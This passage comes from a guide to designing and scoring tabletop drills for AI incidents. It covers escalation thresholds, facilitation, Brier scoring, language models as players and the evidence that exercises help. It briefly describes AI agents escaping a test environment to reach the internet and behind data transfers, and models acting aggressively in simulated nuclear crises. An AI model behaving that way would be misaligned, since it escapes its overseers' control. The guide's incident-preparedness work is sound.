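The second turn also changes the threshold for restricting FlowGPT. If the restriction costs 40 and prevents a loss of 400, the government should act once the probability of that loss reaches 10%. Once criminals can switch to the open-weight rival, the same restriction might prevent a loss of only 50, which raises the threshold to 80%. The total damage may be higher than before, but restricting FlowGPT prevents less of it. Players who focus on the total will restrict FlowGPT because the situation is worse,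 when they would do better to protect hospitals and power stations. A plan should therefore set a threshold for each action and recalculate it when the action becomes less effective.

### Two Moonshots and the time left

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercises, players could not verify a US company's claim to have built AGI. Their recommendations depended partly on how much time they thought they had. Predd and colleagues found that players who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' estimates of the time available depended on what each of them meant by AGI.

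The waiting formula shows how two sensible people can disagree here. Suppose both think there is a 30% chance that the company's claim is true, supporting it would cost 40, and experts could check the claim in a month. One adviser thinks a month's delay would cost the country 50 if the claim is true, so her threshold is 44% and she wants to wait for the experts. The other expects the first mover to win for good and puts the cost of delay at 300, so his threshold is 12% and he wants to support the company tonight. They may spend an hour arguing about whether the claim is true, even though they agree on its probability and differ only on the cost of delay.

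A facilitator can prevent this by asking each player to estimate two numbers, the probability and the loss from delay. If the players' estimates of the loss vary more than their probabilities, the group should discuss why time matters. The players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give a durable advantage, which is the missing information. Girven also lists the ability to act quickly among the common themes of the six runs.

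Some of the disagreement was about which losses mattered most, as well as about timing. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. For the first group the main loss is a Chinese victory, and for the second it is a dangerous AI system, whoever builds it. No threshold can settle this, because the rule needs a single figure for the loss and the two groups would count different things in it. Elected leaders should settle such disputes, preferably before the crisis.

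### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A fixed threshold speeds up decisions when time is short. The World Health Organization's rules list diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must always report, so officials don't have to debate whether a single case is serious enough. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats both this list and DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, as precedents for AI. DORA sets numerical thresholds and counts incidents together if they share a root cause. Counting related incidents together would suit FlowGPT, where hundreds of small attacks through one model might each look routine.

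Fixed thresholds also help with accountability. Officials and scientists agree on them before anyone is under pressure, so outsiders can examine the assumptions in advance, as Marzocchi and Woo argued in 2007. After a false alarm, an inquiry can trace how the decision was made. A duty engineer who isolates a data centre at 15% under an agreed rule is in a much safer position than one who does so on a hunch.

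But people can game a threshold once they know it. A developer that must notify the government at a 10% probability has a reason to report 9%, and an intruder can stay just below the limit for an alarm. Separating the people who estimate the probability from those who would lose by acting on it would help. In MESIMEX, Marzocchi, Sandri and colleagues ran the forecasts from Bologna, using only the official bulletins and deliberately avoiding personal contact with anyone in Naples (*Real time eruption forecasting during a volcanic crisis*, 2007). An AI company could similarly have a team outside the product division estimate the probabilities. To find out how easily an adversary could stay below a threshold, the organisers can run one session in which the red team knows what it is.

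A threshold developed for one situation can also fit another badly. *Short term eruption forecasting for crisis decision support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* took settings from earlier work on other volcanoes and tested them in an area where the next eruption could break out almost anywhere. Combined with the cost-loss rule, those settings put areas well beyond any observed activity into the evacuation zone. The rule was the same, but its inputs came from a different kind of volcano. AI incidents vary at least as much, so a threshold that a company worked out for a misbehaving chatbot may be useless for an agent with access to a payment system.

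In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado stress that a threshold works only if someone has the data, at that point in the incident, to detect that it has been crossed. In the FlowGPT case, adding up the attacks would require the developer's usage records, but the government saw only what the developer chose to share.

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's national security case, its written argument that the system is safe enough. This definition doesn't depend on probabilities or damage. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If OpenAI had claimed in such a document that its test environment was closed, the agent that reached the internet in late May would have triggered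 a report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Many trivial events also weaken a claim slightly, so the agency might receive far more reports than it could read. A threshold this low is tolerable for notifications but far too sensitive for triggering a shutdown.

The case for using judgement rather than a fixed rule is strongest when an action affects many people in different ways. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that accountable officials should make such choices, because they involve questions of legal powers, civil liberties and economic costs that technical experts cannot settle. Those officials need a written assessment of the observations, the competing explanations, the confidence in each conclusion and the remaining disagreements. The assessment should also record who decided, when and why, which gives judgement some of the accountability of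 a fixed rule.

The better choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. Fixed thresholds suit low-risk or reversible steps, such as copying logs, notifying the government, waking the chief executive or disconnecting a system for an hour. For a long shutdown or a public accusation, the threshold should only force a decision by a set time, much as the asteroid agencies' thresholds trigger planning without committing anyone to a mission. The person in charge can then overrule the calculation, provided she writes down her reason first. If an organisation keeps these notes from every drill, it can check after a dozen sessions whether the hidden truth supported its managers' reasons for overruling the threshold, or whether they mostly disliked the consequences of acting.

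## Running the session and scoring the players' judgement

The cost-loss rule requires a probability, and few groups state one unless asked. So in each turn, the facilitator has to get an estimate from every player and a decision from the group before anyone learns what happens next.

### The order of a session

A four-hour session could have a 20-minute briefing, five half-hour turns, a ten-minute break and a one-hour debrief. Each turn follows the same steps.

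| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the inject and ask what it means | 5 |
| Write down a private estimate | 3 |
| Show the estimates and debate them | 12 |
| Write down a second private estimate | 3 |
| Decide what to do and record it | 7 |

The facilitator releases the next inject only after the decision is recorded in the log, because a player who has seen the forensic report can no longer honestly say what she would have done without it.

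The briefing covers the players' roles, the priors, the time each action takes and the ground rules. Facilitators usually ask players not to argue with the scenario, but this rule needs a limit in a drill about evidence. Players should accept that the cloud provider exists and that data is moving, but they may doubt any report about the cause. The facilitator should also say who will see the estimates. If the players' managers will see them, people will write whatever is easiest to defend, so it is better to put code numbers on the cards and show managers only the group's results.

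Players should not see the injects in advance. The spokesperson's office of South Korea's disease control agency shared its scenarios two weeks before an exercise on Ebola and bird flu, according to *Implementation of Risk Communication Tabletop Exercise and Areas for Improvement*. Sharing them early suited an exercise meant to check procedures, but in a rolling-uncertainty drill it would reveal the later evidence too soon.

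### Private estimates, in numbers

People can agree on a word for a probability while disagreeing about the odds. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind and got answers from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). This is one anecdote, but the people who disagreed were professionals who had approved the sentence together. Official definitions also differ, with "likely" meaning 55% to 80% in US intelligence reports and at least 66% in reports by the UN's climate panel.

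In the cloud provider example, a player who calls AI agents an "unlikely" cause might mean 5% or 30%, which are on opposite sides of the 10% threshold for isolating the data centre.

The first estimate should be private because people adjust to whoever speaks first. If the head of security opens with 60%, an engineer who had thought 10% may say 40%, and the evaluators never learn how she read the inject. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that Tom Mouat, a British wargame designer, asks participants to judge the odds independently and reveal their answers all at once. In groups of fewer than about 20, Mouat uses the median, so that one extreme answer has little effect, and he records the spread as a finding in itself. His cards run from 10% to 90%, which is too coarse for a drill in which the benchmark starts at 5%, so players should write any whole number from 1 to 99.

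Suppose four players write 12, 15, 20 and 60%. The facilitator asks the players at 12% and 60% to explain their estimates first, and the most senior person to speak last. It helps to ask the first two what they would have expected to see if the cause were a broken server. Often one of them has noticed something the others missed.

The second private estimate shows whether the debate changed anyone's mind. If all four players move to 60% and nobody can name a new reason, they have probably deferred to a confident colleague. The players don't need to agree on a probability before they act. All four original estimates are above 10%, so if no further test is on the way, they can isolate the data centre and argue about the cause later.

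### Marking every document as exercise material

A realistic inject can do harm if someone outside the exercise mistakes it for real. The exercise recording that led to real aircraft being launched in November 1979 had leaked from the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). According to Eurasia Review, none of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. A company may lack the kind of checks that caught NORAD's mistake, and an employee who receives a forwarded copy of the fictional forensic report could shut down a real data centre or call a journalist.

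The word "EXERCISE" should be in the file name, the subject line and the text, because people copy paragraphs without their headers. Players can say it at the beginning and end of phone calls. Eurasia Review also recommends giving exercise accounts permissions that expire and cannot trigger real operations, then testing the barriers by deliberately removing a label or sending a simulated order towards a real system. For a tabletop exercise, organisers mainly need invented names for outside companies, a list of exercise phone numbers and an agreed phrase that means a real emergency has begun. The phrase is essential if duty staff play at their desks, where real alerts arrive next to invented ones.

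### Pace, unexpected questions and leaving the script

Instructors at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic have run 25 exercises on INJECT, a web platform that delivers injects automatically and logs what players do. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* draws its advice from questionnaires and from discussions among eight instructors. The exercises had 743 participants, mostly students, though this total probably counts many people more than once because the same course took part in several exercises.

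One common failure was that the exercise stalled because the next inject depended on an action the designers had thought obvious but the players never took. A facilitator needs a second way to deliver every important inject. If nobody asks for a forensic comparison, for example, the forensic team can offer one after ten minutes.

Software can keep an exercise on schedule, but the facilitator still has to notice whether a quiet group is thinking or stuck. She should slow the players down when they agree too quickly. She should also hold them to the decision deadline, even if they are having a good argument, because a real intruder would not wait for them to finish.

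Players will also ask questions that the scenario doesn't cover. The facilitator can say that nobody knows yet, or that finding out will take two hours of scenario time. She should take about the same time to answer every question. If some answers come at once and others take ten minutes, players learn which questions the designers considered important. The INJECT instructors prepare email replies for unexpected questions as well as expected ones, which helps keep response times even.

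When the facilitator has to rule on whether an action works, she can follow a written rule, adjust the rule's result or rely on her own judgement. Epstein measured how much this choice matters, using AI models as referees in an exercise about the Hugging Face attack. A script supplied all 378 actions, so no people played. The referee set the number a die had to reach, and the rolls stayed fixed. When the same model ruled on the same actions a second time, 3–6% of the outcomes changed if it started from the rulebook's number, compared with 14–16% if it used only its own judgement.

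This preprint measures only how consistent the rulings were, so it cannot show which were right. Human facilitators may also be more or less consistent than these models. But small inconsistencies can matter, because one of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every repeat run changed how often it appeared. A facilitator who runs the same drill for several teams should therefore start from a written rule and note her reason whenever she departs from it.

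The facilitator has good reason to leave the script if the exercise stalls, a real emergency occurs or a player's move makes the next inject impossible, but not to rescue players from a wrong conclusion. If she hints that the developer's denial counts in the developer's favour, the players' next estimates will reflect her view of the evidence.

### Lessons from Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a game about competition to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three facilitators learned from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form two government teams and two technology company teams. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

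In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, describes them in its own words, and decides how to spend its research effort. The limit of two actions forces the team to prioritize. All teams commit to their choices before seeing the others', so, as with private estimates, no team can adjust its choices to fit another's. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices at once.

Several of the lessons apply to any exercise:

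- **Meet in person if possible.** Players in the same room were often more engaged and more inventive, while those online were more easily distracted by email. The facilitators also struggled to follow many video chats and private messages at once, so an online session needs a second person to track them.
- **Let people play roles they know.** Even American players found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. In a drill for a cloud provider, the head of security should play the head of security.
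- **Give the notes to someone else.** The facilitators completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so parts of their account rest on memories up to four years old.
- **Compare rulings between facilitators.** They differed slightly over matters such as how a government could nationalise a company. They learned from each other's experience, but this also means that their conclusions are not independent.

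The game's conclusions about AI policy are less well supported than its lessons about facilitation. For example, the facilitators report that companies outpaced governments in most playthroughs, but they had designed the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. The same three people created the game, ran it and wrote the account.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to release the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team accepted, although many players worked on AI or were training to do so. This result is harder to attribute to the rules, though the conditions for winning may have encouraged teams to go ahead. For a drill, it suggests that reminding players they can wait is not enough. The facilitator should also ask what they would lose by waiting and what they would learn.

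### The debrief

Players should discuss their reasoning before they learn the cause of the incident, because afterwards many will explain why they suspected it all along. With the estimate cards on the table, the facilitator goes through the injects one at a time and asks what each player thought at that point. She then reveals the cause and the benchmark.

The students in the INJECT exercises consistently wanted more time in the debrief to compare their decisions with those of other teams and hear why the designers had built the scenario as they did. Their instructors believe that most of the learning happens at this stage, though they did not measure it. In a study that Epstein co-wrote, a panel of 16 exercise experts agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing are important, but would not call realism essential. This is only expert opinion, but an organisation that is short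 of time should cut the fake news broadcasts before it cuts the debrief.

### Why the Brier score misleads in a single drill

In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a simple way to score probability forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, the correct answer counts as 1 if it is yes and 0 if it is no. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probabilities and the correct answers, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

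Suppose AI agents did cause the data transfers. The table compares two players' estimates with the benchmark. Each player gave one estimate before the first inject and one after each of the four.

| | Estimates that AI agents are responsible (%) | Brier score | Average squared distance from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 5, 15, 29, 15, 79 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Anna | 5, 10, 60, 50, 90 | 0.43 | 0.047 |
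| Beth | 5, 12, 35, 20, 60 | 0.58 | 0.009 |

Anna has the lowest, and therefore best, Brier score, and she even beats the benchmark. This is mainly because she raised her probability for AI agents to 60% after the second inject, when nobody had demanded a ransom by morning. That evidence justified only 29%. She turned out to be right about the cause, but anyone who leaned towards AI agents for no reason would also have scored well.

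The formula for the average score shows how much of it is luck. If AI agents are responsible with probability q and a player says p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right, q(1 − q), is the same for everyone, even a perfect forecaster. The other term is the player's error. After the second inject, q is 0.29, so Anna's 60% scores 0.302 on average and the benchmark's 29% scores 0.206, a difference of about 0.1. But the benchmark's score for that turn is 0.50 if AI agents are responsible and 0.08 if they are not, so in a single drill the ending can easily outweigh the difference in judgement.

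Evaluators can remove most of this luck by calculating (p − q)² directly, where q is the benchmark. The last column of the table shows the results, and Beth scores much better than Anna.

#### Finding the mistake

Scoring players by their distance from the benchmark can count one mistake several times. If Anna had responded perfectly to the denial, her estimate would have fallen from 60% to 39%, still far above the benchmark's 15%. Evaluators can see which inject she misread by comparing how much each one changed her odds with how much it changed the benchmark's.

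| Inject | Benchmark odds | Anna's odds |
|---|---|---|
| Activity at machine speed | × 3.3 | × 2.1 |
| No ransom demand | × 2.4 | × 13.5 |
| The developer's denial | ÷ 2.4 | ÷ 1.5 |
| Forensic match | × 22 | × 9 |

The player reacted far too strongly to the missing ransom demand and somewhat too weakly to everything else. This feedback gives her something specific to work on, unlike a score of 0.43.

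#### What depends on the designers' likelihoods

Any comparison with the benchmark depends on the designers' likelihoods, but the Brier score does not, because it uses only the estimates and the outcome. Even so, Anna's jump is a mistake under almost any assumptions. A factor of 13.5 would be right only if somebody demanded a ransom by morning in about 93% of the cases that AI agents did not cause, including those caused by states and broken servers.

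Anna's reaction to the forensic match is harder to judge. When the designers set the likelihoods, one expert argued that states could easily copy the developer's tools. If so, the match should multiply the odds by only 4.2 instead of 22, and the final benchmark is 42% instead of 79%. Anna's factor of 9 lies between the two multipliers, so evaluators should not count it as an error. They should not mark Beth down either, because her final 60% lies between the two benchmarks.

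Two checks hardly depend on the likelihoods. A player's estimate should fall after the denial and stay the same after a noise inject.

The Brier score becomes more useful over many drills. AI agents are responsible in three of the 20 versions that share the first three injects. A player who says 50% after the third inject scores 0.25 every time, while one who says 15% averages 0.13. If the organisers base their drills on real incidents, they can also use the score to test the designers, because players who keep beating the benchmark may know something that isn't reflected in the likelihoods.

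### From decision log to after-action report

The note-taker fills in one row of the decision log per turn. In the version below, the provider expects a forensic result the next day, and a day's delay would cost $50 million if AI agents are responsible.

| Inject | Belief in AI agents: median (range) | Action | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine speed | 20% (12–60%) | Copy the logs, then block the accounts | Useful whatever the cause | Data moving through other accounts |
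| No ransom demand | 35% (20–65%) | Ask the AI developer to pause its tests | Costs us little | Proof that no tests are running |
| Denial | 30% (10–50%) | Keep the data centre connected until tomorrow | Waiting is cheaper below 44% | New transfers, or a forensic match |
| Forensic match | 75% (50–90%) | Isolate the data centre | Far above the 10% threshold | The developer confirms that it has stopped its agents |

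Recording belief and action in separate columns lets evaluators distinguish a bad estimate from a bad decision. If a day's delay cost $300 million, the threshold for acting before the test would be 12%, so waiting at 30% would be a mistake even if the estimate were reasonable. The last column records the team's own conditions for acting, so the team has to explain itself if the match arrives and it does nothing.

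After the session, an evaluator looks in the log for delays, missing information and decisions that nobody felt entitled to make. Each problem worth fixing becomes a row in the after-action report. For an exercise in early January, it might look like this:

| Problem | Cause | Change | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request for a pause took 40 minutes | Nobody had the developer's night-time number | Exchange emergency numbers with AI developers | Head of partnerships | 31 January |
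| An engineer waited for permission to block the accounts | Only the head of security could give it, and she was on a plane | Give the duty manager the same authority | Head of security | 15 February |
| Three players found the denial suspicious | They did not ask what an innocent company would say | Add that question to the incident checklist | Training manager | 28 February |

The organisers should test the changes after the due date, for instance by calling the developer's new number at night. The Korean disease agency made finding improvements one of its exercise's three formal objectives, which gives organisers a reason to keep working after the session ends.

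### Language models as writers, players and tutors

Language models could reduce the work of preparing and running a drill. Recent studies describe promising tools, but few have tested whether people learn more with them.

#### Writing scenarios

The main risk of letting a model write injects is that it will contradict the hidden truth. Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, reduces this risk by having designers specify the events, evidence and learners' tasks before a model writes selected passages from that specification. Härer tried this on one exercise with eight events and six pieces of evidence, in which a phishing email leads to a ransomware attack. The parts were consistent with each other and the exercise ran in the training software, but these checks cannot show whether learners judge incidents better after such an exercise.

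The INJECT instructors found AI assistants helpful for small jobs, such as keeping a character's voice consistent across emails, writing variants of an inject and finding gaps in the scenario's logic. The assistants could not replace the instructors' judgement about an exercise's goals or difficulty.

In a rolling-uncertainty drill, a model can also add evidence by accident. If it is asked to write the developer's denial, it may make the company sound evasive because guilty companies in stories often do. A colleague who doesn't know the hidden truth should read each inject and say which explanation it favours. If the denial's tone makes her suspicious, the designers should rewrite it.

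#### Playing roles

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and options as groups of US business students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25–54% of cases in the first round and 16–33% in the second, which only three of the simulations had. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' about 17–33% of the time. By the second round, the models matched the students little or no more often than chance. That doesn't make the models' choices bad, since two groups of students might also have disagreed.

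The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about how to defeat an opponent. This would be a weakness in a red team. But in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played 21 simulated nuclear crises against each other and behaved much more aggressively. They sometimes reduced the violence under pressure but never conceded or withdrew, according to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). How a model behaves in an exercise may therefore depend heavily on the options and instructions it receives. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites evidence that rewording a crisis prompt, or simply running it again, changes models' decisions.

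Designers who want a model to play the intruder should run it many times beforehand, discard replies that break the written rules, and use the same approved replies with every team. This loses some of the model's flexibility but keeps the teams comparable.

Models can also play the public. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes simulated residents who receive emergency messages and decide whether to pass them on or evacuate. Each message a resident passes on goes to a random 70% of the others. A crowd like this could show players how a vague announcement turns into a rumour, but how fast it spread would depend on the designers' choice of 70%.

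#### Tutoring players

*AgentBnB* (Anwar and Liu, 2025) turns a card game about cyberattacks into a browser game for one person with AI teammates. A separate AI tutor gives hints in eight steps, where it first waits and watches, then asks questions, and reveals the full solution only at the end. Four graduate students tried the game for about an hour each, and all answered the three questions correctly in a quiz afterwards. There was no quiz beforehand and no comparison group, so they may have known the answers already.

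The students were more willing to use the AI version (4.25 on a five-point scale) than the cards (2.25). But in the survey they had to imagine preparing for a job interview within a few days, and they read that the card game was designed for a group with a human facilitator. They also had no cards to try. Their answers show that a solo game appeals to someone who has to practise alone, which was already likely.

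A tutor could still be useful between drills, when no facilitator is available. It should not know the hidden truth, because its hints might reveal it. It could instead ask the question Anna skipped after the second inject: if a state were responsible, how likely is it that nobody would have demanded a ransom by morning?

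## Whether the drills work and how they can mislead

When organisers say that an exercise works, they may mean that the players feel better prepared, that they show better judgement in the next drill, that they act better in a real incident, or that their organisation fixes what the exercise exposed. The Kirkpatrick model, which medical educators often use, similarly separates people's reactions to a course from what they learn, how they behave afterwards and what results follow. Plenty of evidence shows that players feel better prepared, but much less supports the other three claims.

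### Feeling better prepared

Most players say that an exercise helped. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after PanPRET-1, a pandemic tabletop exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. The figure for the 2024 asteroid exercise was 91%. Such ratings are informative only if bad exercises get lower ones. If 85% of participants would also agree after a useless exercise, the likelihood ratio is 1 and organisers can't use the rating to judge whether theirs worked.

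Asking people after a real emergency is more useful. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in the UK in 2017, 79 of them to the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. Thirty-six of the 86 had recently taken part in a major exercise. The table gives some of their average ratings.

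| | Took part in an exercise (36) | Did not (50) |
|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Their own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |

Only the first row shows a clear difference. Skryabina and colleagues compared the groups on 18 measures like these. If the measures were independent, the probability of at least one result this strong (p = 0.001) arising by chance would be less than 2%. But staff weren't randomly assigned to the exercises. One interviewee recalled that some colleagues had wanted to take part, and keen people may feel better prepared even without an exercise.

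### Judging better the next time

The best evidence that brief training improves probability estimates comes from a survey in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Friedman asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners to estimate the chances that statements were true, for example, that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true less than 60% of the time, and 68% of the officials had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

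Before the survey, Friedman had a randomly chosen group spend about two minutes on an explanation of this bias, which included a graph of earlier officials' mistakes. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Because he assigned people at random, the explanation very probably caused the improvement. Still, the trained group did worse than someone who always answers 50%, who would score 0.25.

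About 91% of the gain came from greater caution, as officials moved their answers closer to 50%. Moving toward 50% could do harm in a drill about a rare cause. Friedman advises people to treat an outcome they think unlikely as closer to a 40% chance than to 10%. A player in the cloud provider drill who followed this advice would start with a 40% probability that AI agents were the cause, instead of 5%, and would isolate the data centre before seeing any evidence. When players have a well-founded prior, the cautious estimate is close to it.

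He also asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions of this kind they added up to 110%. Asking about a single explanation seems to make it more believable, so a facilitator who asks only about AI agents may push up the estimates for that explanation. She should ask about all four explanations and make sure the estimates total 100%.

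Friedman could survey each official only once, so he doesn't know how long the benefit lasts. He cites more encouraging results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study led by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues. Forecasters randomly assigned to a one-hour online course predicted geopolitical events significantly better than the others did, and some of the project's training methods had lasting effects. However, the project's forecasters did not have to decide how to respond to an unfolding incident.

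Research on cyber exercises has looked at success within the exercise itself. In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) studied 76 learners in 23 teams using the INJECT platform in late 2024. They graded each team's emails by the level of thinking involved, from an acknowledgement to a judgement about whether to notify the authorities, and compared that with the level the task required. Each level of mismatch reduced the odds of completing a task by about a third, but the mismatch and the grade together explained only 4% of the variation in success.

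A model that used the wording of the emails and the activity logs did much better. Given one completed task and one missed task, it would rank the completed one higher about 80% of the time. A facilitator could use such a model to spot a team that is stuck. But Borchers and colleagues did not test the learners before and after, so their results can't show whether anyone learned to handle incidents better. The results are also only correlations, and a skilled team would probably both write better emails and finish more tasks.

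A direct test of a rolling-uncertainty drill would be simple to design but hard to recruit for. After a first drill, half the players would receive feedback on their estimates. Everyone would then play a second drill with a different scenario, and evaluators would compare the two groups' distance from the benchmark. If feedback reduced the average squared distance by a third, from 0.03 to 0.02, and the standard deviation between players were 0.03, the experiment would need about 140 players in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Few companies could spare that many people, but a university platform or a government series of drills might recruit enough.

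### Acting better in a real incident

Manchester's health services held two exercises shortly before the bombing on 22 May 2017. On 22 March, 108 people, mostly commanders, took part in Exercise Elsa, a tabletop exercise on distributing about 400 casualties among hospitals. A week later, staff practised the plan in real time in Exercise Socrates, which simulated 187 casualties from a suicide bombing and shooting at Manchester airport. The real bombing left 116 people in need of treatment.

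In interviews, responders described what they had done differently because of the exercises. One had learned to leave space in the operating theatres for patients with head injuries, and said this changed who went to surgery that night. A hospital treated injured parents and children together, which nobody there had considered before. Managers also used an unfinished plan for distributing casualties because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Ambulance controllers therefore didn't have to phone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. These accounts are more convincing than a rating because they link a particular decision to something the person practised.

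Skryabina and colleagues overstate their findings by calling them strong objective evidence. The findings rest on responders' self-reports, and the study did not measure waiting times or survival. In the survey, people who had taken part in an exercise rated their own performance about the same as those who had not. The exercises may have made little difference, or the people who attended may have helped their colleagues enough that both groups did equally well. Some interviewees described such help. The comparison group was also partly trained, since almost half had practised their organisation's plan in the previous three years.

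Five of the 13 responders (38%) who took part in the tabletop exercise, Elsa, said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 24 of 28 (86%) for the real-time exercise, Socrates. Many of the Elsa participants were commanders, so the gap may partly reflect their jobs. Still, the gap is a good reason not to rely on discussion alone. Managers can learn from a rolling-uncertainty drill when to isolate a data centre, and an operational drill can then show whether the engineers are able to do it.

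The conditions in Manchester were unusually favourable. The attack came two months after the exercises and closely resembled one of their scenarios. One responder, who had panicked for a few minutes before finding her instructions, wasn't sure she would have done as well six months after the exercises. Most AI incidents will probably happen longer after an exercise and resemble it less.

No study appears to test whether tabletop exercises improve the response to a real AI incident. The evidence is limited even in public health. The review *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* examined 118 papers in full and found 15 that met its criteria. One of these only describes the lessons from 31 tabletop exercises.

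AI companies could start collecting better evidence now. When they investigate an event like the Hugging Face attack, they could record which responders had played a relevant exercise, how long ago, and how quickly each escalated the problem. A handful of incidents would prove little, but pooled records from several companies might eventually show whether responders who had practiced escalated faster.

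### Fixing what the exercise exposed

An exercise can be worthwhile even if the players learn nothing, as long as the organisation fixes a fault it reveals. In Manchester, staff fixed some basic problems after the exercises, so they could concentrate on supplying blood on the night of the attack. NASA made progress on some of the 11 gaps that its 2022 asteroid exercise revealed. National governments have a weaker record of acting on pandemic exercises.

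#### Cygnus and Crimson Contagion

In October 2016 the UK held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. Public Health England, the agency that ran it, concluded in 2017 that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Its report listed 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed work on only eight of them by June 2020. The government did not publish the report until October that year.

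Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises about an influenza virus that spreads from China. A draft report that October described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and states that struggled to obtain supplies. The public learned of the report in March 2020, when the *New York Times* published its findings. The American case is weaker evidence than the British one that governments neglect lessons, because US officials had only a few months to act before Covid-19 arrived, while British officials had more than three years.

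Both exercises identified real weaknesses, so they worked as tests. But fixing everything on the British list might still have left a serious gap. On 19 November 2026 the Inquiry reported that the UK had been unprepared for large-scale Covid-19 testing, contact tracing and isolation, according to *Нов доклад разкрива провал в началото на COVID-19 пандемията*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but for several months the country had no system for mass testing.

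Cygnus was poorly suited to finding this gap. It tested a plan for influenza, and its scenario began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus was already widespread, so players had no chance to try to contain it. According to Gândul's *Regatul Unit simulează o uriașă pandemie*, a Romanian news report, the Inquiry also found that plans made before 2020 focused on coping with large numbers of deaths rather than preventing them.

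Skryabina and colleagues describe two kinds of learning that help to explain the problem. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects a particular procedure, while in double-loop learning it also questions the assumptions and policies behind that procedure. An after-action report that assigns every fault an owner and a deadline mainly encourages single-loop learning. To encourage double-loop learning, evaluators can end the report by asking which assumption everybody in the room shared. In the cloud provider drill, the players might all have assumed that the AI developer could stop its own agents.

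#### What Pegasus changed

The UK's next national pandemic exercise avoided some of these limitations. Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025 with thousands of participants, used an enterovirus instead of influenza. Its three core days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the disease's emergence, containment and mitigation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025).

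On the first day, players learned that the virus had already spread from a fictional island to Malaysia and Singapore. Ministers considered whether early travel restrictions could keep it out of Britain. In the next phase, advisers told the government's crisis committee that they could not rule out transmission by people without symptoms. The players therefore had to decide how to contain the virus before they knew how it spread, which Cygnus had not required.

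Pegasus's effects outside the exercise are harder to identify. In March 2026 the government published a new pandemic strategy to replace its 2011 one, with about £1 billion for health protection. The measures include larger stocks of testing supplies, new services for mass testing and contact tracing, and a draft law covering a range of diseases. UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* says early findings from Pegasus directly informed the strategy, but does not identify a measure that resulted from them. The strategy also draws on the real pandemic and the Inquiry, and either could explain all of these measures.

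The full report should make this clearer. The Inquiry recommended regular national exercises, with a report published within three months of each one. In January 2026 a minister promised the Pegasus report for the following winter, after a final recovery phase in the summer, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). By then more than a year will have passed since the first three phases, though the government can argue that the exercise ends only with the recovery phase. It would help if the report stated, for each lesson, what the plan was before Pegasus and what officials decided to do differently afterwards.

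### How a changing probability can mislead

Rolling-uncertainty drills have some weaknesses of their own, and players can learn the wrong lesson even when the facilitator does everything right.

#### Numbers without an agreed model

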